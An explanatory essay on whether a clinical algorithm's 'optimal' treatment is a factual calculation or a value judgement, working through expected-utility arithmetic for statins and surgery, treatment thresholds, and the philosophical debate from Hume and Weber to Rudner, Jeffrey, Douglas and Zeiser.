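# Is an algorithm's optimal clinical treatment a technical result or a value judgement?

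## What does it mean for an algorithm to call a treatment optimal?

Some medical software predicts illness, and some also recommends a treatment, often as the "optimal" one. In mathematics, an optimum is the option that makes a stated quantity as large or as small as possible, but in a consulting room, "this is the optimal treatment for you" sounds like advice about what to do. People disagree about whether an algorithm's recommendation is the result of a calculation, right or wrong in the way a sum is, or a judgement about what is good for a patient, which no calculation supplies by itself. The answer affects whether doctors should defer to the recommendation as they would to a laboratory test, and who is responsible when a patient does badly.

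Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe an imaginary patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Chemotherapy might give her more time, but palliative care, which treats the symptoms but not the cancer, would spare her the side effects. Her physician, Bob, enters her details into a program that optimises for quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. The program recommends palliative care and gives no reason. Bob would have chosen chemotherapy, but studies have shown that the program's recommendations lead, on average, to better medical outcomes than physicians' unaided judgement, so he recommends palliative care.

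Bob may think he has passed on a finding. Whether he has depends on how "better" was defined, and therefore on how this kind of program selects an optimal treatment.

### The calculation

The standard method comes from medical decision analysis, which doctors and statisticians began to develop in the 1950s. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that the central step is to separate the chance that something happens from how much it matters if it does. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) applies the method to a decision about statins, which lower cholesterol, and this section uses the same example.

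The calculation starts from the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status. It also needs a list of possible actions, which in the simplest case are prescribing a statin and not prescribing one. The algorithm can only call a treatment optimal if someone has put it on that list.

The program also needs the probability of each outcome under each action. This must be a causal probability, which describes what would happen to a patient like this one if her doctor gave her the drug. The outcomes of people who were taking the drug may differ from this because those people may have been sicker to begin with. Randomised trials estimate the causal probability directly. Hospital records can also be used to estimate it, but only if the analyst has measured every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and Weisenthal points out that the data alone cannot confirm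 this.

Large trials have measured the benefits and harms of statins. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) estimate that if 10,000 people at raised risk take an effective statin for five years, 500 will typically be spared a major vascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke. The drug causes mild muscle symptoms in about 1% of people, mostly in the first year, and serious muscle disease in about one per 10,000 each year. It also causes diabetes in some people, most of them already close to the diagnostic threshold. The team pooled 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants to check 66 other harms listed on product labels, and found a statistically reliable excess for only four. *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*, a modelling study, counted cancer among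 the possible harms whether or not the effect was statistically significant, but the trials that Reith and colleagues cite found no detectable effect on cancer. Disagreements over this part of the calculation are about what the drug does, and more data can settle them.

The last input is a utility for each outcome, a number for how good the outcome is by the standard of whoever supplies it. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to obtain one. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks how much time in good health a person would accept in place of a longer time in a worse state. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in the worse state for certain and a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference between the two, and the chance of normal health at that point is the utility of the worse state.

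With these parts in place, the formula for one patient is short:

EU(t) = Σ P(o | do(t), x) × U(o)

Here x is the patient's data, t is a treatment, o is an outcome and U(o) is its utility, meaning how good the outcome is. P(o | do(t), x) is the probability of the outcome if the doctor gives treatment t to a patient with data x, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". A treatment's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The optimal treatment is the one on the list with the highest expected utility.

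Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a major vascular event over the next five years, and a statin would cut it to 15%, in line with the benefit that Reith and colleagues report. Five years with no event and no side effects have a utility of 1. The patient tells her doctor that five years that include a heart attack or stroke would be worth three and a half good years to her, which gives a utility of 0.7. She would give up three months of good health to avoid the muscle symptoms (a loss of 0.05) and about nine days to avoid taking a daily pill (a loss of 0.005). These utilities are made up for illustration, and the arithmetic leaves out diabetes and the rarer harms.

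Without the statin, her expected utility is 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 1, or 0.94. With it, the same sum gives 0.955. Subtracting 0.0005 for a 1% chance of muscle symptoms and 0.005 for taking the pills leaves 0.9495, so the statin is optimal. A second patient has exactly the same risks but dislikes daily medication so much that she would give up about five weeks to avoid it, a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.005. Her total with the statin is 0.9345, below the 0.94 she gets without it, so the optimal treatment for her is no statin, even though every probability is the same.

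People do differ in this way. Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, showed 304 American adults their own ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with and without a statin, along with the drug's known harms. Of the 120 whose risk was 10% or more, 59% said they would definitely or probably take it. The participants came from a paid online panel and on average answered only a little over half of a short knowledge quiz correctly, so some of the spread may reflect misunderstanding rather than differing values. But the higher-risk people who answered every question correctly also disagreed, although there were very few of them; eight wanted the drug and six did not.

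The spread would also remain if people agreed on which outcomes are worst. In *Iranian general populations' and health care providers' preferences for benefits and harms*, a survey of 1,085 people, the general public and health workers ranked outcomes similarly, and the public worried most about severe stroke and least about muscle disease. The two patients above could both accept that ranking, but they disagree about how much weight to give a small, certain nuisance against an unlikely disaster.

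### Four kinds of system

Weisenthal thinks the full calculation is intractable for most treatment decisions, partly because utilities vary so much between patients. Working systems replace part of it with something easier to get, and they fall into four kinds.

The most familiar kind of treatment algorithm is a risk score with a threshold. The 2026 American cholesterol guideline uses the PREVENT equations to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends drug treatment at a risk of 5% or more, and calls it reasonable between 3% and 5% after doctor and patient have discussed it. The equations contain no utilities. The threshold serves that purpose, since it turns a prediction into an action. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain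 Event*, note that the best threshold can differ between groups of patients, while guidelines commonly apply one threshold to everybody.

Reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time, suits illnesses that require a series of decisions, as in intensive care. The designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome or step. The method then produces a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every state a patient might be in. It is the method closest to the formula above, with reward in place of utility. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games, but designers may not experiment on patients that way. They often train these systems on past records instead, and so face the same problem of unmeasured causes.

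A large language model, by contrast, is trained on text and answers questions about treatment in prose. Weisenthal argues that the usual training teaches a model to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly, and that neither step involves patient outcomes. If the training text on statins emphasises side effects, the model's answer probably will too. So a chatbot may call a treatment "optimal" without any expected-utility calculation. Its advice may still be good, and Weisenthal sees a use for chatbots within a proper decision analysis, for example in listing a drug's risks and benefits. Researchers also try to steer such models towards a patient's priorities. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) includes a set of instructions with worked examples, in which a patient who puts long life first should get more aggressive care and one who puts quality of life first should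 get less.

The remaining kind of algorithm ranks patients rather than treatments. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, for instance, ranks adults waiting for a liver by how many days of life a transplant is predicted to add over five years. Choosing the "optimal" recipient for an organ leaves another patient without it.

### Facts, values and "ought"

All these systems combine statements of fact, which describe how things are or would be, with value judgements, which rate something as good, bad, better or worth its drawbacks. "A statin would cut this patient's risk from 20% to 15%" is a statement of fact, while "Avoiding a stroke is worth five years of daily pills" is a value judgement.

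The classic text on how facts and value judgements relate is a paragraph in Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume remarks that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then suddenly start using "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. The change is easy to miss, but he writes that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the author must explain how it could follow from statements of a quite different kind. Later philosophers turned the remark into the rule that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is.

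Under this rule, the description "chemotherapy would give Alice six more months, with severe discomfort" does not imply "Alice ought to have chemotherapy" without the further premise that the six months are worth the discomfort. With the opposite premise, the same medical facts support palliative care. Muralidharan and colleagues make the point with two other patients, Hal and Sal, who are equally ill with cancer and each have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them another six months and a good deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and is not waiting for anything in particular, while Sal wants to be there for a birth in the family. Plausibly, Sal would benefit from the treatment and Hal would not. Even a program that predicted both courses of illness perfectly would need information, or an assumption, about what the extra months were for.

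Calling a claim a value judgement leaves open whether it can be true, so it doesn't imply that the claim is a matter of taste. Hume located vice and virtue in the feelings of the person who judges, but one can accept the gap between "is" and "ought" without accepting that view. The English philosopher G. E. Moore denied that anyone could define goodness in terms of natural facts, and still held that some things really are good. It is a value judgement that a painless cure is better than an equally effective painful one, but hardly anyone would call it a mere opinion.

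Facts about what people value are also distinct from value judgements. A survey or a conversation can establish the fact that a patient hates taking pills, but whether her dislike should decide her treatment is a value judgement. A doctor judges that it should, usually without noticing, whenever he puts her utilities into the formula rather than those of her family or her insurer.

### Two things "optimal" can claim

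Bob's program supports, at best, the conditional claim that if the goal is to maximise QALYs, palliative care scores highest for Alice, given what the program learned from past patients. But Bob recommends palliative care to her unconditionally, without stating a goal. His recommendation assumes that QALYs are what should count in her case, which she has given some reason to doubt.

Hume's account allows for conditional claims. Earlier in the same part of the *Treatise*, he accepts that reason can guide conduct by discovering causes, and so finding the means to an end that a person already has. Someone who picks the wrong means has made an error of fact. A conditional claim about treatment can be false in the same way, if the probabilities are wrong or the search missed a better option. Experts can then show that it is false without discussing anyone's values.

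Even a true conditional claim may be hard to use. Muralidharan and colleagues observe that Bob, who knows the program's goal, still does not know why it recommended palliative care. The program may have predicted discomfort so severe that Alice herself would have refused chemotherapy, or it may have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. In either case, the recommendation might suit her after all. Because the program is a black box, Bob has only its track record of usually recommending the treatment that maximises QALYs.

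People often leave out this condition when they call a treatment optimal. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared several forms of AI advice for doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who received the form called "Recommended Treatment" chose an "optimal" treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who received a list of options to avoid. These figures depend on some standard for what counted as optimal, and anyone who reads 56.3% as the share of decisions that were right has accepted that standard.

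### Three positions

One view holds that an algorithm's optimum is a technical result because a drug's effects on a given patient do not depend on who is asking. On this view, a correct calculation deserves the same deference as any other measurement. Weisenthal compares an ideal system to a calculator that works out the average blood pressure of a roomful of people, which a chatbot or a human could only guess.

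The opposing view is that the output is a value judgement, even if it is calculated mathematically. Yu and colleagues argue that every model in medical decision-making has required its makers and users to make value judgements, even the short equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. On this view, a doctor who follows the program is deferring to somebody's opinion about what matters.

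One compromise is to say that the output is a technical result, but only relative to a goal that someone chose. This fits Weisenthal's statement that the treatment problem has one optimal solution "for each patient utility function". The compromise may be right, but it requires the goal to be fully separable from the rest of the calculation. If value judgements also shape the probabilities, or the choice of which outcomes to count, then the calculation is not purely technical even once the goal is fixed. Adding "relative to a goal" also seems pedantic where every reasonable person shares the goal, as with stopping a haemorrhage. In such cases, the plain claim that the treatment is optimal may simply be true.

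## Once the goal is fixed, is the best treatment a matter of fact?

The idea that an optimum is a technical result once a goal is chosen is more than a century old. In 1904 the German sociologist Max Weber became joint editor of a journal that published research on social conditions and also criticised government policy. *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) explains how the journal could do both and remain scientific. Weber argues that researchers can judge means but not ultimate ends. They can work out whether an action will achieve an end, what else it will bring about, and what the person would have to give up that they also value. They can also show that an end is unachievable, or that two of a person's aims conflict. The choice between ends belongs to the person who acts. Weber adds that inaction also favours some values over others, so a doctor who withholds a drug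 because science can't settle what matters most has not stayed neutral. Many social scientists now reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, but Hammersley (2017) argues that it is mostly sound and that its critics have largely misunderstood it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later made the idea more precise. In *Science and Human Values* (1960), he separates instrumental value judgements, which rate an action as good for reaching a stated goal, from categorical ones, which rate the goal itself as good or as better than another goal. Hempel shows that an instrumental judgement can be rewritten as a claim that the action will definitely or probably lead to the goal, or that the goal is out of reach without it. The rewritten claim contains no moral words, and researchers can test it like any other empirical claim. They can establish, for example, that a large dose of morphine will end an incurably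 ill person's intolerable suffering, and perhaps that other measures would prolong both the life and the suffering. According to Hempel, researchers cannot determine from such findings whether relief should come before survival.

### The case for a technical result

Applied to a treatment algorithm, Weber's and Hempel's points combine into this argument:

1. Someone has fixed a goal, which consists of a utility for each outcome and a rule for combining utilities with probabilities.
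2. What would happen to the patient under each treatment, and how probably, does not depend on whether anyone approves of that goal.
3. Given the goal and the probabilities, arithmetic determines which treatment scores highest.
4. So the conditional claim "given this goal and this evidence, treatment A scores highest" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of the goal.
5. The unconditional recommendation "give treatment A" follows only if this goal is the right one to pursue for this patient.
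6. The predicted effects of the treatments do not show that it is.
7. So the conditional claim is a technical result, while the unconditional recommendation also contains a value judgement.

For the patient who minds daily pills only slightly, the total was 0.9495 with the statin and 0.94 without it, assuming the drug would cut her risk from 20% to 15%. If the trials enrolled people unlike her, and the drug would really cut her risk only to 19%, her total with the statin is 0.9375, and the program chose the wrong treatment by her own standard. Given her utilities, the statin is better only if it lowers her risk by more than about 1.8 percentage points. A good enough trial could show whether it does, and the result wouldn't depend on what her doctor thinks of her utilities.

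The best reason for calling the output technical is that even people who reject the goal can check the claim. An oncologist who thinks QALYs are a terrible guide to the last months of life can still confirm that palliative care would give Alice more QALYs than chemotherapy.

The check is harder, but still possible, when the program is a black box. Muralidharan and colleagues describe how developers might train such a program on past cases in which experts have marked one treatment as correct because it maximised QALYs. The developers can then test it on cases left out of the training. If it did well, Bob would have good evidence for the conditional claim in general and weaker evidence that it holds for Alice, even if nobody could tell whether the program calculates QALYs.

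### The missing premise

Bob's advice to Alice still needs the premise that QALYs are the right goal for her, and more accurate predictions won't show that this premise is true. Hempel borrows an idea from the French mathematician Laplace and imagines consulting a demon that knows every law of nature and the position of everything in the universe. The demon could describe the consequences of each choice in full detail, but the person consulting it would still have to decide which set of consequences was best.

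Doctors and patients can disagree about the goal of treatment, even though they nearly always seem to share one. Weber made a similar point about public hygiene and factory inspection, where everyone seemed to want the same thing and to disagree only about how to get it. He thought this agreement was often partly an illusion, and that it disappeared as the questions became broader. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, accepts that the patient's recovery and health are plainly the overall aim of treatment, but notes that people may disagree about which side effects are acceptable and, near the end of life, about the aim itself. Even the decision to stop a haemorrhage depends on a premise about the goal, which is clear when the patient has validly refused a transfusion.

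Fixing the goal also requires a rule for choosing under uncertainty, in addition to a list of utilities. Hempel points out that mathematicians have proposed several such rules, and that they often select different options as optimal. Suppose an operation offers a patient a 95% chance of full health, with a utility of 1, and a 5% chance of death, with a utility of 0. A drug would certainly leave her in a state with a utility of 0.8. The operation has the higher expected utility, 0.95 against 0.8. But the drug is optimal under the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Hempel concludes that a decision requires value judgements both to assign the utilities and to pick the rule.

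How much choice remains about the rule depends on how the doctor obtained the 0.8. If the doctor used a standard gamble, the patient has said that she values the certain state as much as an 80% chance of normal health and a 20% chance of death. She should therefore prefer a 95% chance of normal health to that state, and a program that followed maximin would override her preference. If the doctor used a time trade-off, she only compared a longer life with a shorter one, with no risk involved. Her answer therefore doesn't show how much risk she would take, and someone still has to decide how cautious the program should be.

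Hempel claimed more than the argument needs. He held that a categorical judgement such as "killing is evil" is neither true nor false, because it expresses a standard of conduct and doesn't describe anything. Franco shows in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science* that Hempel and other mid-century defenders of value-free science relied on this theory, which many philosophers reject. Philippa Foot, for example, argued that some evaluations do follow from descriptions, since anyone who grants that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect can't then deny that it was rude. If something similar were true of "better for the patient", "give treatment A" might follow from facts alone, but those facts would have to include what makes the patient's life go well. A program that has predicted only her survival and side effects hasn't established what makes her life go well, so the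 argument holds for such programs even if Hempel was wrong about morality.

### When is the evidence strong enough?

So far the probabilities have counted as the factual half of the calculation. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't produce even this half without value judgements. His paper is called *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Everyone agreed that scientists' values influence which problems they study. Rudner made the stronger claim that values are part of scientific reasoning itself:

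1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

A factory that tests a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand far more certainty than one that tests belt buckles for defects. Philosophers now discuss this as inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner also finds it in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests a drug at the conventional 5% significance level accepts that, if the drug does nothing, about one trial in twenty will seem to show an effect. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook whose author admits there is nothing sacred about such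 levels.

The statin calculation contains a decision of this kind. The modelling study counted cancer among the drug's possible harms. Leaving out every harm that fell short of statistical significance might have meant ignoring a real danger, but including them all, as the study did, risked putting patients off a useful drug because of harms it doesn't cause. An analyst who has to set a treatment threshold this year can't wait for more data, so they have to decide which mistake would be worse.

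Replying to Rudner, Jeffrey (1956) argues in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He agrees that the evidence one needs depends on how bad a mistake would be, but adds that this depends on what people are going to do. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inject a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inject a child. A scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe is bound to serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead reports the probability, the vet and the doctor can each combine it with the utilities that fit their case.

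Jeffrey also explains why people find it natural to talk of accepting hypotheses. A skater can be 80% confident that the ice will hold, but if it breaks she can't fall in only part of the way. Surgeons similarly either operate or don't, which can make it look as if they must first turn a probability into a certainty. Jeffrey thinks they can act on the probability directly, by weighing what they would gain if right against what they would lose if wrong. The expected-utility formula is one way to do this.

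Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a 90% probability for a hypothesis accepts another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%, and that accepting this also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. His answer is consistent, because a person can be 90% confident of rain without accepting any theory about how confident she should be. But a scientist who publishes a probability presents it as the one the evidence supports, and Jeffrey conceded that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He also conceded that science doesn't look much like his description of it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them.

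The developers of a medical program that displays "7% risk", and the hospital that bought it, have accepted that its probabilities are accurate enough to use on patients, although the program itself has not accepted anything. How accurate the probabilities need to be depends on what happens to patients when they are wrong. Jeffrey's proposal removes a value judgement from each individual prediction, but the decision to trust the program still involves one.

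In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over the years, several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and reached different tumour counts, partly because some slides were hard to classify. Calling every doubtful slide a tumour may lead regulators to restrict a chemical more than they need to, while calling none of them tumours may leave people exposed to a carcinogen. The pathologists' decisions are part of the data before anyone calculates a probability. The same can happen when pathologists label photographs of moles as cancerous or benign for a program to learn from. In principle they could record how sure they were of every label, but someone would still have to decide that those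 records were good enough.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas separates a direct role for values from an indirect one. Values play a direct role when someone treats them as reasons for a conclusion, for instance by accepting that a drug is safe because patients need it. Douglas rules this out when scientists are assessing evidence. Values play an indirect role when they help determine how much evidence is enough, which she thinks is legitimate and unavoidable.

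Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, disputes that scientists must weigh one error against another. In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), he argues that they can hedge their findings until no reasonable person would doubt them. His proposal is easier to follow than Jeffrey's because it doesn't require an exact probability. If a team can't tell whether a drug lowers a patient's risk by two points or by seven, it can report that range. If it can't rule out a rare harm, it can say so. Betz thinks that a well-hedged finding can be as secure as the countless facts everyone relies on without asking how serious a mistake would be.

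Hedging helps, since displaying a range is more honest than displaying a single figure with false precision, but it probably does not remove every value judgement. The team still has to decide how wide to make the range and which remote harms to mention. Doctors may ignore a list of every conceivable harm, or withhold a good drug because of it, but they may miss a danger if the list includes only well-established harms. A defender of Betz can reply that these are decisions about what to say, and that everything the team says is still beyond reasonable doubt. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where to draw the line between science and giving advice.

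They also disagree about how closely belief and action are connected. Franco recounts how Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, objected that Rudner had treated accepting a hypothesis as the same as acting on it, when a person can accept that something is true and still refuse to act on it. James Leach, a later defender of Rudner, replied that someone who accepts a hypothesis is at least disposed to act on it when the occasion arises, and that this is enough for the consequences of acting to bear on whether it is reasonable to accept it. Hempel had taken a middle position. He agreed that rules for accepting hypotheses presuppose values, but thought the relevant aim in pure research was reliable, systematic knowledge, with no practical use in view. That argument may work for a theory about distant galaxies, but it is much harder to apply to a program that predicts strokes, because its developers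 build it for doctors to act on.

Nobody in this dispute thinks that the seriousness of a mistake can change what a drug does. If a statin lowers a patient's risk by one point, it does so however much evidence her doctor demanded before believing it. The claim that a treatment is best for a given goal is therefore still true or false, and to that extent the argument for a technical result holds. Rudner and Douglas add that the people who supply the probabilities need value judgements to decide when the evidence is good enough, so two competent teams with the same goal and data could give the program different numbers.

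### Should the software only describe?

If a recommendation always assumes a goal, developers could build systems that don't make recommendations. Like Jeffrey's scientist, such a system would only provide predictions, and the doctor and patient would supply the values. Zeiser calls these systems descriptive and contrasts them with prescriptive systems, which propose a course of action. Suppose a program classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous". The doctor could remove it, monitor it or leave it alone, and the classification doesn't determine which is right for the patient.

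The proposal has clear advantages. It leaves the decision about what matters to the people who should make it, and one prediction can serve patients with different priorities. The two statin patients could use the same estimate and reach opposite decisions without either having to override the software.

Still, a number that describes something can also serve as a recommendation. Zeiser discusses a neural network that predicts, from past decisions, which therapy clinicians would choose for a woman with breast cancer. Each output is a statistical claim about doctors, and it may well be accurate. But the network's developers suggest that physicians can read the probabilities as "recommendation scores", and a physician who does so adopts the earlier doctors' goals without learning what they were. Zeiser therefore classes the system as prescriptive. The same thing can happen with the mole if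 a busy doctor reads "potentially cancerous" as "remove it".

Zeiser mainly objects that even a purely descriptive system can favour certain goals. He draws on Rudner, Douglas and the philosopher Justin Biddle, who lists the decisions made before a program produces any output. Developers choose what to predict, how to measure it, which data to collect and whether the results should meet some standard of fairness. They often make these choices by intuition and never write them down, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether she would have made the same ones. Zeiser's concern is an attributability gap, in which a decision does not express the judgement of the person who formally made it. His examples differ in whether they also undermine the claim that predictions are factual.

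The choice of what to predict has the most influence on treatment. Suppose Bob's program made no recommendation and only displayed Alice's chance of surviving six months with and without chemotherapy. Even if every figure were accurate, the display would favour longer life over comfort and steer them towards chemotherapy, because it would leave out nausea and exhaustion. Bob could partly correct this if he noticed the omission and looked up the side effects elsewhere.

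Other problems come from the data. Zeiser cites a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin, largely because the training data represented them poorly. A program that examines moles could fail in the same way if its developers trained it mainly on photographs of pale skin. That would be a factual error, and testers could find it by comparing the program's predictions with biopsy results in each group of patients. But before testing, someone has to make a value judgement about which groups are worth testing separately and how many errors are tolerable in each.

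Two accurate programs can also give the same patient different probabilities, and this is harder for a doctor to notice. Suppose 1,000 moles look exactly alike in photographs and 100 of them are cancerous. A program that uses only the photographs will give each mole a risk of 10%. Suppose also that 200 of the moles belong to people over sixty, and that 60 of these are cancerous, compared with 40 of the 800 that belong to younger people. A program that also uses the patient's age will give the older group a risk of 30% and the younger group 5%. Both programs are accurate in the sense that their percentages match how often cancer turns up. A doctor who removes every mole with a risk above 8% will operate on a thirty-year-old if she uses the first program but not if she uses the second.

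Age is easy to record and makes the prediction more informative, so developers have little reason to leave it out. When they decide whether to include an expensive genetic test, or a patient's ethnicity or postcode, they have to weigh better predictions against cost, privacy and fairness. A doctor who sees only the final percentage can't tell how they weighed them.

Zeiser notes that doctors already depend on other people's judgement whenever they rely on a published study or a colleague's word. He treats the loss of ownership as a matter of degree, which depends on how well the user understands the system and how closely its built-in values match her own, and he leaves open how much it matters in a given case. His objection is serious for a doctor who thinks a descriptive program has left every value judgement to her. But it doesn't show that a program that describes is no better than one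 that recommends, because a doctor who is told only the risk of cancer still has to ask the patient how she feels about a scar.

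## Where do value judgements enter the calculation?

Before a program can recommend a treatment, its developers must decide which outcomes count, over what period, and how much weight each one gets. They must also decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, and how high a probability must be before it leads to treatment. Evidence informs all of these decisions but doesn't fully settle any.

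### Outcomes, periods and weights

Take an invented patient who must choose between surgery and conservative care. Surgery carries a 10% risk of immediate death and otherwise gives her five years. Conservative care gives her three years at a quality of 0.95, on the scale where full health is 1. Suppose that these predictions are exactly right. The optimal treatment still depends on what the program maximises:

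| What the program maximises | Surgery | Conservative care | Optimal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive in one year | 90% | 100% | Conservative care |
| Life-years | 4.5 | 3 | Surgery |
| Life-years within the first three years | 2.7 | 3 | Conservative care |
| QALYs, if quality after surgery is 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.85 | Conservative care |
| QALYs, if quality after surgery is 0.65 | 2.93 | 2.85 | Surgery |
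| The same, with each year worth 3% less than the year before | 2.75 | 2.77 | Conservative care |

Surgery gives more life-years on average because a 90% chance of living five years averages out at 4.5. But a patient who, like Alice, mainly wants to live until a birth in the family should avoid an operation that might kill her at once. Researchers can check the 10% risk of death from surgery, and if it were actually above 40%, conservative care would give more life-years. They can also test whether an easily measured outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, predicts outcomes that patients care about. But no trial could show that a longer life on average matters more than being there for the birth.

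Developers can leave more of this judgement to patients by predicting several outcomes. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025) describe a European project that is building such tools for breast cancer, prostate cancer and melanoma. For each treatment, the researchers plan to predict survival, side effects and aspects of quality of life such as sexual well-being. But someone still has to choose which outcomes to include, and a program gives no weight to any that are left out.

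The choice of period matters here because all the extra time surgery offers comes late. Surgery yields more life-years than conservative care only if the program counts more than three years and four months. Developers may stop earlier for a practical reason, such as the length of the available trials. Evidence can show how long a treatment's effects last and how unreliable longer-range predictions become, but it can't show that a patient's fifth year is unimportant. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which stops counting after five years, raises the same problem for people waiting for a liver.

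Analysts can also include later years but count them for less, which economists call discounting. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* recommends it to account for the timing of benefits and costs. In the last row of the table, a discount of 3% a year changes the optimal treatment. Discounting is a value judgement if the reason for it is that sooner is better than later. The probabilities should already account for the chance that the patient may not live to enjoy the later years, so that chance shouldn't be a reason to discount them as well.

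The remaining input is the quality weight for life after surgery. Conservative care scores 3 × 0.95, or 2.85, and surgery scores 4.5 times the quality weight, so surgery scores higher if the weight is above about 0.63. Interviews can establish how people who have had the operation rate their lives. But Yu and colleagues point out that interviewing every patient takes a long time, so analysts commonly use average quality weights from population surveys. If the average is 0.65 and this patient's own figure is 0.6, the program will recommend surgery even though the patient's own answers favour conservative care, and a more accurate population survey wouldn't correct that.

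Analysts can at least find out whether a disagreement about weights affects the decision. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary an uncertain number and see whether the recommendation changes. If everyone involved puts the weight for life after surgery between 0.7 and 0.9, their disagreement doesn't matter, because the analysis recommends surgery throughout that range. New facts can also make a disagreement irrelevant. If a hospital reduced the risk of death to below 5%, surgery would still be recommended at a weight of 0.6. Researchers have run similar checks on reinforcement learning systems by changing the reward function.

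### How high must the probability be?

Many programs don't compare treatments like this. They estimate the probability that a patient has a disease, and a doctor treats her if it is above a decision threshold. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to calculate that threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which starts from two quantities:

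- B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, meaning her utility with treatment minus her utility without it.
- H is the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease, meaning her utility without treatment minus her utility with it.

If p is the probability of disease, treatment brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. It is worth giving when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

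pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and dividing by B + H gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a program gives a patient a 12% probability of disease. If the benefit of treating someone with the disease (B) is nine times the harm of treating someone without it (H), the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the doctor should treat her. If B is four times H, the threshold is 20% and the doctor should not. Among 100 patients like her, 12 have the disease and 88 don't. If each unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm, treating all 100 does 88 units of harm. The benefit is 108 units if B is nine times H, but only 48 if it is four times H. Two doctors could agree on the 12% and on the drug's effects but still reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat someone unnecessarily.

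B and H also depend on facts. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a preventive drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking when the patient's risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A trial can establish whether the reduction is a tenth or a fifth, but not whether the side effect is as bad as a heart attack.

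Djulbegovic and colleagues do the same calculation with a real trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. The patients had already had one clot and completed six or twelve months of treatment. Over a further six to twelve months, 42 of 594 patients on placebo had another clot (7.1%), compared with 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%), a relative reduction of 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 4.8% divided by 0.81, or 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3%, so the same trial data can give thresholds that differ more than twentyfold.

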